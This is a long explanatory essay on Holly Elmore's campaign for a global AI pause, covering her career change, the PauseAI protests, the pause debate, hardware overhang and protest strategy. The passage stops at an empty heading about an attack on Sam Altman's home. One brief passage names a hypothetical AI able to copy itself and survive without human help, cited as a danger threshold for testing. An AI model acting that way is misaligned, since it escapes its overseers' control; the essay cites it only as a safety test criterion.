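# Holly Elmore on The Inside View: leaving research to organize protests for an AI pause

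## The interview and the career change behind it

Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of more advanced artificial intelligence. In January 2024, while still setting up the organization, she explained the campaign at length on Michaël Trazzi's podcast, The Inside View. A year earlier she had been an animal welfare researcher and had never worked on AI. By the time of the interview she had organized two street protests about AI and was planning a third.

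Elmore came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the field of AI safety grew out of EA. The field's central technical problem is alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many of its researchers fear that nobody will know how to align systems much more capable than people. They worry mostly about frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually train with the most computing power. Elmore wants companies to stop building new frontier models until someone can show that they are safe.

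The podcast's stated purpose is to give people a place to discuss existential risk from AI, the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Trazzi explains in *About* that the name comes from forecasting, where an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the problem at hand and an outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. Trazzi invites people with different views. Three weeks after Elmore's episode, he released one with Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, one of the companies Elmore wants to stop.

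Most of the Elmore episode is a Twitter Space, a live audio room on the social network now called X. Trazzi questions Elmore for about fifty minutes and then brings in listeners. Yaroslav, who works in machine learning, asks whether people should weigh the danger from AI against that of global warming, and whether an American pause makes sense if China doesn't pause. Another listener, Max, asks what a worried person can do. After the Space closes, Trazzi and Elmore talk for another five minutes about computer hardware, which raises what Elmore considers the most serious technical objection to a pause. Trazzi, who has many friends who are AI engineers, shares much of Elmore's alarm but keeps asking how any government would enforce a pause.

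In the listing for *The Inside View*, Trazzi gives the release date as 22 January 2024 and notes that this upload replaced one with faulty audio. The recording can't be much older, since Elmore discusses the mid-January news that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client and invites listeners to a protest outside OpenAI on 12 February. She was talking live and says little about her own history, so her 2023 writing is a better guide to why she changed careers than the transcript, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*.

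### From wild animals to AI

Elmore began a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard in 2013 and helped organize the university's effective altruism group from 2014 to 2020. She described both in a July 2023 grant application on Manifund, a website where people publicly pitch projects to donors. Two advisers left unexpectedly, forcing her to change labs and projects, and she was later very sick for a year. She eventually persuaded her committee to accept what she calls a "minimal dissertation" so that she could leave sooner with the degree. As an organizer she had successes, including a podcast and a fellowship for career advice, and projects that fizzled. She thought her most important work there was advising people one at a time, but expected her fellow organizers to be most grateful for the paperwork and activities fairs that kept the groups going in slow periods. She saw herself playing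 a similar anchor role in a movement for an AI moratorium.

After Harvard she went to Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in effective altruism, to study wild animal welfare, meaning how animals fare in nature and whether people can reduce their suffering. The research turned out to require more sociology and journalism than biology, the field she had trained in. By her own account, she also stopped seeing wild animal welfare as promising, so she was "ready to pivot" when the idea of pausing AI suddenly became respectable.

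The research Elmore left to organize protests was about animals, not AI safety. She had heard the arguments about AI for some ten years through effective altruism, but says she did no work on the subject until April 2023. The application lists machine learning and AI safety as the expertise she lacked most. She argues that organizing the public doesn't require this expertise, because whether to wait before building AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities) doesn't depend on technical details, though she allows that the hardware objection may be an exception. She seems right about organizing, but less so about persuading other people in the field, since several of their objections are about technical details.

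The public mood, or at least what people knew about it, changed in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. PauseAI (2023), in a press release for one of its later protests, described the letter as a call by many notable figures for a six-month halt to the development of frontier models. Polls then showed wide support for regulating AI. Elmore told The Inside View that people in AI safety had always had a reason to avoid the public and the government. They thought ordinary people would not understand the issue and politicians would think them crazy, leaving them with no influence. Elmore took the polls to mean that this reason no longer applied. She thought the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as acceptable to discuss, had moved, and that public campaigning was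 the obvious next step. She expected others in the field to agree, but they were less keen than she had thought, so she ended up doing the work herself.

She made the same argument more forcefully in a July 2023 comment on her Manifund application. She wrote that the letter was imperfect but "extremely effective", and she had no patience with effective altruists who still called it unrealistic. The letter asked for a six-month pause, which no leading company carried out, but Elmore meant that it had affected the debate, because the companies had to answer to the public and many people discovered at the same time that others shared their worry.

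The comment also gives her plainest explanation of why she left her job. She had found that people in AI safety, both technical researchers and policy specialists, were "biased against political advocacy". When she asked how she could help with a pause, several told her they were afraid to do things the AI companies would dislike, because the companies might then stop cooperating with the speaker's own organization or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC was testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and needed access to them. Elmore was appalled, and asked how good such tests could be if the testers had to design them to avoid annoying the companies. In her terms, the field was playing only the inside game, working for change within institutions, and nobody was playing the outside game of public pressure, which would give the insiders something to bargain with. She had no ties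 to the companies or to the organizations that depended on them, and offered to take on the outside game herself.

This picture calls for some caution because the conversations are anonymous and Elmore was arguing for funding at the time. She wrote the comment because she worried that Manifund would rule political advocacy out of scope. On the other hand, any tester who needs a company's permission has the incentive she describes, and she had more such conversations afterwards. In the interview, she reports that people at organizations which outsiders assume oppose a pause tell her privately that they don't. They still ask her to be less confrontational because some other group needs good relations with the labs. In the comment, she explains her career change only with the reason that reflects on AI safety. In the application, which asked for $85,000 to cover six months, she adds that she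 was losing interest in her old field anyway. Both reasons can be true, but the second makes the change seem much less of a sacrifice.

### Two protests

Elmore's first protest took place on Friday 29 September 2023, outside Meta's building on Howard Street in San Francisco. The protesters objected to Meta releasing the weights of its Llama models, which it had been doing since February. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and for practical purposes they are the model. OpenAI and Google kept theirs on their own computers and let customers send in questions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without supervision and remove its safety measures, and Meta can't get the copy back. The protesters therefore called releasing weights "irreversible proliferation".

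Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, called Meta's frontier models "fundamentally unsafe" on these grounds. She asked the company to stop releasing weights, take the risks of AI seriously and take responsibility for the harm its models caused. Her wording combines the claim that the Llama models of 2023 were already dangerous with the claim that a company that routinely releases its models' weights will one day release those of a dangerous model. The second claim is stronger, and Elmore's call makes it by warning about the more advanced models to come.

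About 25 people turned up, and the press coverage was remarkable for so small a crowd. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carried the announcement. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a report that set the protesters' charge against the view that only open development can earn trust. Part of that report survives as beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. Elmore says she could barely handle the interest. She credits the cause with only some of it, and suspects that many of the journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta and could use the protest to turn them into a story. They asked her about other ways the company had angered people, and she learned to watch for what each reporter was after.

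The protest had no visible effect on Meta's conduct. In August 2026 the company was again promoting open models, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was calling for the removal of "hurdles" that hold back American open-source models.

The second protest, on Saturday 21 October 2023, was one of several that PauseAI, an activist network started in the Netherlands that May, had arranged with its partners. The others were planned for cities including Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen, alongside the one in San Francisco. They were timed for the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government was to host on 1 and 2 November. According to the call for the event, *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*, the organizers wanted governments to forbid companies to build a superintelligence,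 with rules that apply before training starts, because a capability is hard to contain once it exists. They asked companies to support a pause in principle, even if none felt able to stop alone, and asked those invited to the summit to put safety before economic growth. Elmore says that the summit's messages had wavered between safety and reassuring industry, and that the protesters wanted to keep it focused on safety.

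The protesters in San Francisco met in a park and wore orange shirts. The shirts got some attention online, but the protest got less press coverage than Elmore had prepared for, and she could not tell whether it had influenced the summit. She thought the Meta protest had probably been more successful.

She offers two explanations, neither with much confidence. The first is novelty: she says the Meta protest was the first AI safety protest in the United States, or at least the first against Meta. Only the narrower claim is correct, because PauseAI's own list of protests includes earlier ones at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May 2023 and at the United Nations building in New York on 3 June. Her second explanation is that when people protest outside a company's office, it is obvious what they want the company to stop doing. The purpose is harder to understand when a crowd gathers in a Californian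 park, in solidarity with crowds elsewhere, over a meeting in England.

The second idea is plausible, and Elmore acted on it when she chose OpenAI for her next protest. But two events aren't enough to tell whether it is right. They differed in target, place and novelty, and she said reporters were already keen to write about Meta. A company the press disliked less might have drawn no more coverage than the summit did. Elmore told Trazzi that she had "not cracked what makes the media interested".

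### PauseAI US

Elmore organized the Meta protest independently, and PauseAI's list marks it as not officially a PauseAI protest. By October she was working with PauseAI, and by the time of the interview she was running it in the US. Joep Meindertsma had founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting a job on hold over the risks of AI, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The Future of Life Institute's letter inspired the name, and the institute has since become the group's largest funder, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

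In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore recalls that donations of roughly $400 to $10,000, from people who did not need a tax deduction, allowed her to quit her job. She also won a grant made out to her personally. Foundations generally give to organizations rather than individuals, so she set one up. California registered PauseAI US as a non-profit corporation on 24 January 2024, two days after the podcast episode came out. Tax-exempt status can take more than a year and a half to arrive, so in the meantime Manifund acted as fiscal sponsor, which let the new organization use Manifund's charitable status. Elmore also started a sister organization, PauseAI US Action Fund, under the section of the tax code that allows more lobbying.

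PauseAI US shares the wider PauseAI network's cause but is a separate legal entity. National organizations like it run their own campaigns, while the global body coordinates, for instance when several countries hold protests at once. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, Elmore says the American group educates the public and elected officials, builds local communities and lobbies for an international treaty. The treaty would halt frontier AI development until it could continue safely and under representative oversight.

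## What Elmore means by a pause, and the objections to it

Elmore told The Inside View that by a pause she means an indefinite, global halt to developing AI more advanced than what already exists. She would stop any training run that uses significantly more resources than current models required. Ideally, governments would agree to this by treaty through the United Nations, as they did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The limit changes as the technology advances, and in January 2024 it was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

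The pause Elmore proposes has no set end date. Governments would tell companies to stop and let them continue only after finding that going further is safe. Yaroslav asked how much safety research would make a pause unnecessary. Elmore wouldn't name a number of researchers or a sum of money, because the research might only confirm that the problem has no solution. She might stop campaigning if researchers could predict what a model would do from its weights, without running it. But she suspects that small mismatches between human values and a system's values may become too large once the system is far more capable than people. If fifty years of pause brought no progress, she would conclude that nobody should build the technology.

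Other people used "pause" to mean different things. In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI. It took place on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. The organizers found nobody to defend the plain six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, though many participants had signed the letter.

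Alexander used the name "surgical pause" for a short halt timed to help safety research most, just before AI becomes dangerous. Its length depends on the lead over rivals. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. A conditional pause starts only when tests show that a model has reached a set level of danger. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued for this version, giving the example of a model that can do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. Its developer would have to stop until it could show that the danger would not arise. Elmore asked Alexander to list her under "total stop", the closest of his categories, though she prefers the word "pause".

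A total stop might never end, which some critics consider a danger. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), saw a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought it more than 50% likely that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century. Elmore told Yaroslav that comparing AI's risks with the risks of going without it matters if the choice is never to build AGI. In the near term, she thinks no other risk comes close to justifying a rushed and faulty AGI. Alexander expects the other dangers to take generations to become critical, so his estimates are compatible with a long pause but not a permanent one.

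Elmore would settle for much less. When Trazzi asked about realistic outcomes, she said it would have been nice if the British summit had capped training at the level of GPT-4. She would also accept a limit on abilities, enforced by demanding tests, under which a model able to run a town by itself would count as unsafe. Another option is to license all AI hardware and let governments halt its use if development became dangerous. She also wants the American president, or a body representing the world, to have emergency powers and some way to shut down a dangerous model.

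She seldom lists these compromises in public because listeners mistake them for her demands. She believes an advocate is most likely to get any of them by asking for the whole pause. The ceiling on abilities is a conditional pause, so she objects more to campaigning for one than to having one.

### The argument against waiting

Elmore thinks it makes no sense to plan on starting a pause at the perfect time, because nobody knows where the danger begins. She compares this to braking right before a cliff without knowing where the edge is, and says anyone who could find the edge would already have solved much of the problem. Laws also take an unknown amount of time to win, so people who want a pause later have to start asking now. And a pause needs to start well before models become dangerous, so that a group that breaks it still has far to go. If the best models are already one step from dangerous,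 a group that gets enough computing power can take that step while everyone else obeys.

She also expects a pause to become less popular as people come to depend on AI, a dependence she calls entanglement. Once a chatbot meets someone's emotional needs, they may resist limits on it even if they still believe the risks outweigh the benefits.

Not all of these points support an immediate halt. Slow legislation is a reason to start campaigning early, but a legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only when a model reaches a certain score. Not knowing where the edge is doesn't determine how far back to stop, either. The need for a margin is a better argument, because it would hold even if someone found the edge.

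The anonymous researcher also wanted a margin, but would build it into the test by setting the threshold low enough that models would reach it well before they became dangerous. Waiting until then would let safety researchers study stronger models and let everyone see how people misuse AI in practice. The eventual pause might last longer, because the will to maintain it should grow with the evidence of danger. It should also win wider support, because most people can agree not to build something very dangerous and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The researcher, who also opposed public pressure for a pause, conceded that an immediate halt would be easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late.

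Elmore replied that nobody knows which abilities signal danger, so nobody knows what to test for. A developer also has to build a model before testing it, so it takes the risk first. She thinks safety research on theory and safer designs could advance without stronger models, especially with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Trazzi objected that the field had started making progress only once it had large language models to study. Elmore asked whether it had made the progress it needed, and he agreed that it hadn't.

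The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. The researcher thought a lasting worldwide ban that also covered research on new designs and chips might be the best outcome, but set it aside as unrealistic. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what governments can be persuaded to do.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that a pause will be most valuable when AI can automate AI research, because progress will then be fastest and mistakes most dangerous. Having two years instead of two months to align a system could make an enormous difference then. He thinks the time gained from an early pause would be less valuable, and that such a pause uses up political capital because it infuriates people who don't share the worry. He would rather use that capital on alignment research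 and government supervision of the companies.

Shulman's objections apply most directly to a voluntary pause like the one in the 2023 letter, where the most careful companies stop and the others catch up. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers, which is what Elmore wants. But even a global pause might do more good later, and asking for it now could still use up political capital. Elmore thinks early campaigning builds support instead, because she expects the idea to become more popular as more people hear about it. She also told Trazzi that advocates should make a case "that will continue to be true", and "pause until it's safe" doesn't depend on guessing the right year.

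### Hardware overhang

Critics argue that a pause would create a "hardware overhang". Chips would get cheaper, and researchers would learn to train equally good models with less computing power. When the pause ended, companies could use all of these gains at once and build a model far beyond anything safety researchers had studied. Gradual progress would have given those researchers a chance to find the faults in weaker models first.

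Suppose a treaty limits every training run to the computing power that today's best model needed. The anonymous researcher cited a 2023 estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability 2.5-fold each year. After five years, the same model would need about 98 times less (2.5⁵), so someone with about 1% of the permitted computing power could build it. A company using the full allowance could match a run about 98 times larger with today's algorithms. If the pause slowed research until the yearly gain was only 1.3-fold, the five-year reduction would be about 3.7-fold (1.3⁵).

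Cheaper chips would add to this. According to the November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which compounds to about 7.3-fold in five years. Combined with the 2023 rate for algorithms, that would give a company that spent the same on training before and after the pause the equivalent of a run roughly 700 times larger.

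More recent estimates of the gain from algorithms vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of about 3-fold a year, but it measured the cost of running models, not training them. For training, a contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter guesses about 10-fold a year, counting better data as well as better algorithms, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Over five years, an annual gain of 2-fold compounds to 32-fold, and one of 10-fold compounds to 100,000-fold.

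A pause would probably lower these rates. The newsletter cites experiments in which most of the gain from algorithms came from two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If that holds generally, a cap on training runs would also limit much of that gain. But companies could keep improving their data, and the same writer thinks better data explains a large part of the progress.

A fixed cap therefore wouldn't give Elmore the pause she wants. At the 2.5-fold rate, governments would have to lower the cap by 60% a year to keep abilities where they were. She accepts that limits on computing power will get harder to enforce, and wants any law to provide for monitoring algorithms too. In the 2023 debate she also suggested raising the cap in planned steps to avoid a sudden jump. This is compatible with lowering the cap only if the cap falls during the pause and rises slowly afterwards.

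Her main reply is that the overhang would be much smaller than critics expect. Without frontier training, she argues, chipmakers would lose their biggest customers, investment in hardware would fall and fewer spare chips would pile up. This assumes that frontier training accounts for most of the demand, which now looks doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power for research, training and inference (running finished models) combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Training alone must have taken a smaller share, and final training runs a smaller share still, since Epoch AI found that final runs account for only a small fraction of spending on computing for research and development.

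Demand for running models is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall. So a ban on frontier training would leave a large market for chips, though investors might build fewer data centers if they no longer expected better models. A pause that also covered the use of AI would reduce demand much further, but it would restrict products that people already rely on, and Elmore's own account of entanglement implies that they would resist.

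### If China doesn't stop

When Yaroslav asked about China, Elmore said that an American pause would not be enough by itself, but that the United States should stop either way. She argued that if the technology is likely to kill everyone, building it first only means dying sooner. She also thinks the leader has to stop first to win the confidence of others. She suggested that China may be developing AI mainly to keep up, and that the government's need to control what chatbots say about the Communist Party slows Chinese companies down, though she said she has no special knowledge of China. Trazzi pointed out that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI, but a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want everyone to stop.

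Her claim about dying sooner persuades only people who think a careful American company would be about as likely to lose control as a careless rival. Shulman thinks it matters a great deal who leads. He expects a unilateral pause to shift influence to the countries that keep going and to make the later race closer, which would add pressure to neglect safety. Nora Belrose, whose essay Alexander quotes at length, predicted that the least cautious researchers would go to work for labs in countries outside the pause, perhaps remotely.

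It is harder to judge whether an American pause would bring China into a treaty, because the United States hasn't tried one. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that countries would not hold back, citing the spread of nuclear weapons. David Manheim answered that arms treaties had limited the number of nuclear powers, and that the world had successfully banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. None of these bans required a country to give up something as commercially valuable as frontier AI, so they are weak evidence for Elmore's hope.

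### The companies' proposals in 2026

In autumn 2026, leading AI companies themselves began to call for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". On 30 November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists five principles in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. He adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

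The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining (the main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Amodei's speed limit would delay development without halting it. Elmore told Trazzi that she would be very happy with a compromise that only slowed development, and the speed limit resembles that. But it falls well short of her pause, because the wait would end after a set number of days, whether or not anyone had shown that the next model was safe.

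Shulman and the anonymous researcher had expected people to become more willing to slow down as AI became more powerful, and these proposals fit that prediction. Amodei's first reason for changing course was that AI had sped up drastically since the summer. But by then AI was already helping to build its successors. Shulman thought a pause would be most valuable at about that stage, while Elmore wanted to stop well before it, because that is when a single violation could do the most damage.

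## Why Elmore thinks public protest works, and the objections

Only governments can impose the pause Elmore wants, and she thinks public pressure can persuade them to do it. She made this argument in her contribution to the September 2023 debate and repeated most of it to The Inside View. She says that the public already favors caution about AI and that politicians respond to voters. AI safety has many people working within companies and governments, but almost nobody pressing from outside. A movement takes time to build, so it has to exist before an alarming event makes everyone pay attention. She thinks "Pause AI" is a good message because it is hard to misread and puts the burden on developers to show that a system is safe before going ahead.

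Elmore thought advocacy on AI was worth trying even if it only occasionally decided the outcome, because so few people were doing it and so much was at stake. She doesn't claim that advocacy usually works.

### Polls and entanglement

The polls that impressed Elmore came out soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, Elmore's former employer, repeated the poll and got 51%. In August 2023, 58% still backed a six-month pause. In another poll that month, 82% wanted AI to be developed slowly and deliberately.

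People can tell a pollster they support a policy without giving anything up. A commenter on Elmore's contribution pointed out that almost half of American adults also say they would ban factory farming. Another commenter, who had worked on a rerun of that survey, replied that support in the rerun was close to 15%. The same commenter expected answers about AI to hold up better, because a pause wouldn't require people to give up something they eat every day. The 2023 figures fit this, since Rethink Priorities' result was lower than YouGov's but still a majority.

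The bigger weakness is that the public worries little about existential risk, the danger that worries Elmore. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which it came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A politician could please these voters with rules on jobs or data centers, without restricting frontier training.

Elmore also expected this support to shrink as people became entangled with AI. She told The Inside View that the 2023 polls were favorable partly because people saw AI as something they didn't need, and that a few good uses, even unimportant ones, would be enough to change that.

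Far more people use AI now than in 2023, but in a 2026 NBC News poll reported by Transformer, AI had a worse balance of positive and negative views than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. So entanglement hasn't won over the public as a whole. It may affect individuals, though, because someone who dislikes the industry can still fight to keep a favorite chatbot. A better test would be to repeat the 2023 question about a pause and compare heavy users with everyone else. For now, the fear that public support will soon disappear looks like one of the weaker reasons to hurry.

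American opinion may also be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Another commenter cited Ipsos polling that put the United States among the countries most pessimistic about AI. Elmore answered that she was writing about American advocacy and that American policy would lead. That is a fair reason to start in the United States, but the pause she wants needs a worldwide treaty, and campaigners in more enthusiastic countries would have a harder job.

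### Inside and outside game

Elmore took her idea of how pressure works from animal advocacy. The Humane League campaigns for food companies to commit to better treatment of animals, and also holds protests. Direct Action Everywhere is more radical, and its members might break into a factory farm at night, take some animals away and film the conditions. A company that faces both groups has a reason to accept the Humane League's terms. Hostility from one group also doesn't stop a company from dealing with another. While the Humane League was campaigning against the meat producer Tyson Foods, the Good Food Institute welcomed Tyson's investment in a startup making meat without slaughter.

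Elmore thinks AI safety had built only the inside half of this arrangement. With enough outside pressure, she wrote, AI companies might beg the Alignment Research Center to test their models, and the center would no longer have to worry about losing access. She also thinks the inside game confuses people, because it seems odd for researchers to help build a technology they believe could kill everyone.

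Others in the field have made milder versions of this complaint. In a survey from about 2024, reported in Transformer, 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's mistakes, and "being too insular" was among the most common answers. Elmore gave a harsher explanation in June 2025, writing in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that effective altruists see themselves as a technocratic elite and are disappointed by the chance to rally the public. The gap between the field and the public has since narrowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute did much to shape the debate about existential risk, have turned to public outreach, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders.

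One objection is that if the public already agrees, campaigners should skip the public and talk to politicians. The campaign group ControlAI did roughly this in Britain. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. The group contacted politicians by cold email and reached the public through advertisements.

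This is good evidence for Elmore's claim that politicians no longer treat talk of extinction as crazy, but it isn't evidence that protest works. Signing up to a campaign is also much easier for a lawmaker than voting to restrict a rich industry, and pressure from voters should matter most in that kind of vote.

### Organizing before a warning shot

People at AI safety organizations have told Elmore to wait for a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that alerts the public to the danger. They expect people to rise up afterwards almost without effort. She agrees that campaigning would be easier then, but she told The Inside View that movements that look spontaneous usually had organizers and a network already in place, ready to act. She also worries that no warning will come, because the first serious accident could be the catastrophe.

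She also doesn't trust the public to recognize a warning. People used to think it would mean something if a machine passed the Turing test by conversing so well that nobody could tell it from a person. By 2024, readers were often unsure whether a person or an AI had written something, and most no longer thought much of it. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E, some people were unimpressed because they assumed Photoshop already worked that way.

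This strengthens the case for having someone ready to explain an event, but it also makes warning shots less useful to organizers, who may have only weeks before people get used to it. The shift in opinion that brought Elmore into the field happened without a movement. Trazzi pointed out that campaigning in 2019 for a pause would have been mostly wasted effort, and that ChatGPT made it much easier. Elmore replied that trying to pick the right moment "seems doomed".

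KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions launched a newer organization, Irreplaceable, in August 2026. By 20 October it was holding rallies across 50 American cities and campuses. It could move that fast because its founders already knew how to organize, which supports Elmore's point about networks. But they had learned to organize in other causes, so AI safety didn't have to build the whole network itself.

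### What people hear in "Pause AI"

Elmore prefers "Pause AI" to "Align AI" or "Regulate AI" because she thinks people who misunderstand it will probably still support slowing down. People who misunderstand alignment might support work that makes AI more capable, and "regulation" can include rules that achieve nothing. The anonymous lab researcher thought she was badly underestimating how people can misread a message and how much harm that can do.

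Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, pressed her on this in October 2023, in a conversation that jacobjacob published as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles worried that people would take the slogan to mean stopping all AI, including narrow systems that could save lives. Elmore answered that she thought she did mean both development and deployment. Three months later, she gave Trazzi a narrower definition that covered only AI more advanced than what then existed. If she can switch between the two definitions, her listeners will too. Both would slow AI down, as she says, but the broader one would give up far more of AI's benefits.

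She also wants the slogan to shift the burden of proof onto AI developers. One commenter objected that societies have usually let inventors go ahead and regulated them once harm appeared. American drug companies, for example, did not have to prove safety until 1938. The same commenter warned against relying on public opinion about safety, because in almost all of the 20 countries surveyed, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. Others replied that builders and toy manufacturers have to meet safety standards, and that people should not have had to wait for Hiroshima before asking the makers of nuclear weapons to guard against accidents.

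Elmore answered, and repeated to Trazzi, that "technology" is too broad a category to reason from. It includes weapons, which people usually leave out when they say new technology always turns out fine. This rebuts the claim that AI must be safe because cars and computers were, but it doesn't show that a general halt is better than making each developer prove its own system is safe. In practice the two policies could look alike, because Elmore would let development continue once developers could show it was safe.

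### Whether pressure makes AI safer

In the 2023 debate, the anonymous researcher opposed campaigning for public pressure even though it might succeed. The researcher argued that companies would put their effort into safety work that looks good, while the best alignment research is technical and hard to explain. At the extreme, compliance and public relations staff would replace safety teams. The researcher thought the best alignment work was happening at the AI companies, so the risk to that work was reason enough to oppose such a campaign.

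Governments might make the same mistake. The researcher's examples from environmental policy include bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. The researcher also imagines the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Politicians might then regulate the method heavily, and companies might switch to letting AI improve itself, which the researcher considers much more dangerous.

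The researcher accepted that pressure gets results, and that a group with crude demands can help a negotiator with careful ones. But the researcher argued that this works best when everyone knows which policy to aim for, and nobody in alignment does. Elmore had already addressed this objection, saying that advocates supply the general intent of a law and legislatures work out the details. She added that if people in AI safety stayed out of politics, companies and politicians would shape public opinion without them.

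The researcher's objection seems strongest against vague demands. A company can answer a call to "be responsible" with a press release, but a halt to training is harder to fake. However, Elmore expects compromises and would welcome some of them, and a compromise based on tests and reports would make it easy for companies to look safer than they are.

By the end of the conversation that jacobjacob published, Miles was convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing, but not that advocating a pause would make the world better. He thought that political systems are chaotic, that people who try to steer them get little feedback on whether their theories are right, and that actions often have the opposite of the intended effect. He had gone to the Meta protest with a sign reading "Careful Now" because he fully believed little else that would fit on a sign.

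Miles told Elmore that it is difficult to warn people that AGI is dangerous without also telling them that it is possible and powerful. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is an example from AI safety's own history. It warned a wide audience about existential risk but, according to Transformer, also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

Elmore replied that technical work is just as unpredictable. In biology, her own field, an experiment can fail sixty times in the same way and then suddenly work. She didn't believe the world had enough time to rely on alignment research alone. Audiences also take away a message broader than a policy, that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option. These points remove the presumption that staying in research is the safe choice, though they don't show that advocacy will help. Afterwards, Miles still didn't want to protest but wanted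 somebody to do it.

### Hostility and the radical flank

Commenters on Elmore's 2023 contribution were more worried about tone. One thought politics was going surprisingly well, with sensible bipartisan talk in Congress and a safety summit on the way. The commenter asked whether Microsoft executives would have signed a public statement on extinction risk if protests had started six months earlier. Elmore herself had named politicization as the biggest danger. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to pause AI and his opponents would immediately reject the idea. She thought AI would become a partisan issue anyway, and that the best protection was a movement with many kinds of people in it.

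Another commenter, David, wanted the movement to commit to being considerate, since a polite campaign can turn hostile more easily than a hostile one can turn polite. Elmore agreed to begin politely and ruled out violence, but she refused to rule out hostility. A third commenter worried that she would lose patience. She has since become harsher, at least towards people in her own field. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic, her public comment was one word, "Sellout". Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* presents an interview in which Elmore criticizes several respected figures in AI safety, including the host.

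Elmore told The Inside View that PauseAI's protests must be nonviolent and non-disruptive, because it was one of the first groups in the field and she wanted it to be "unimpeachable". But she would be glad to see another organization perform stunts like those of PETA, the animal rights group known for provoking outrage. As a vegetarian, she often heard that she was fine as long as she wasn't PETA. She thinks the people who said this were changing their minds about animals without noticing. David had met people who had become less receptive because of rude vegans, and he guessed that PETA does more harm than good.

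Elmore's confidence comes from her years in animal advocacy. In 2023 she wrote that the presence of radical vegans can make institutions more willing to deal with moderate animal advocates, and that people in that movement seldom fear that stunts will discredit everyone. David had often heard that fear. Elmore also argued that moderate groups tend to get the credit for changes that the radical flank, a movement's more extreme part, brought about by moving the Overton window. David thought such effects plausible but wanted more research.

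David also cited research by Simpson and colleagues (2018), which suggests that violent protesters lose public support because they seem unreasonable. This supports Elmore's ban on violence but doesn't show whether a nonviolent stunt by another group would help or harm PauseAI. That part of her strategy rests on her own experience.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

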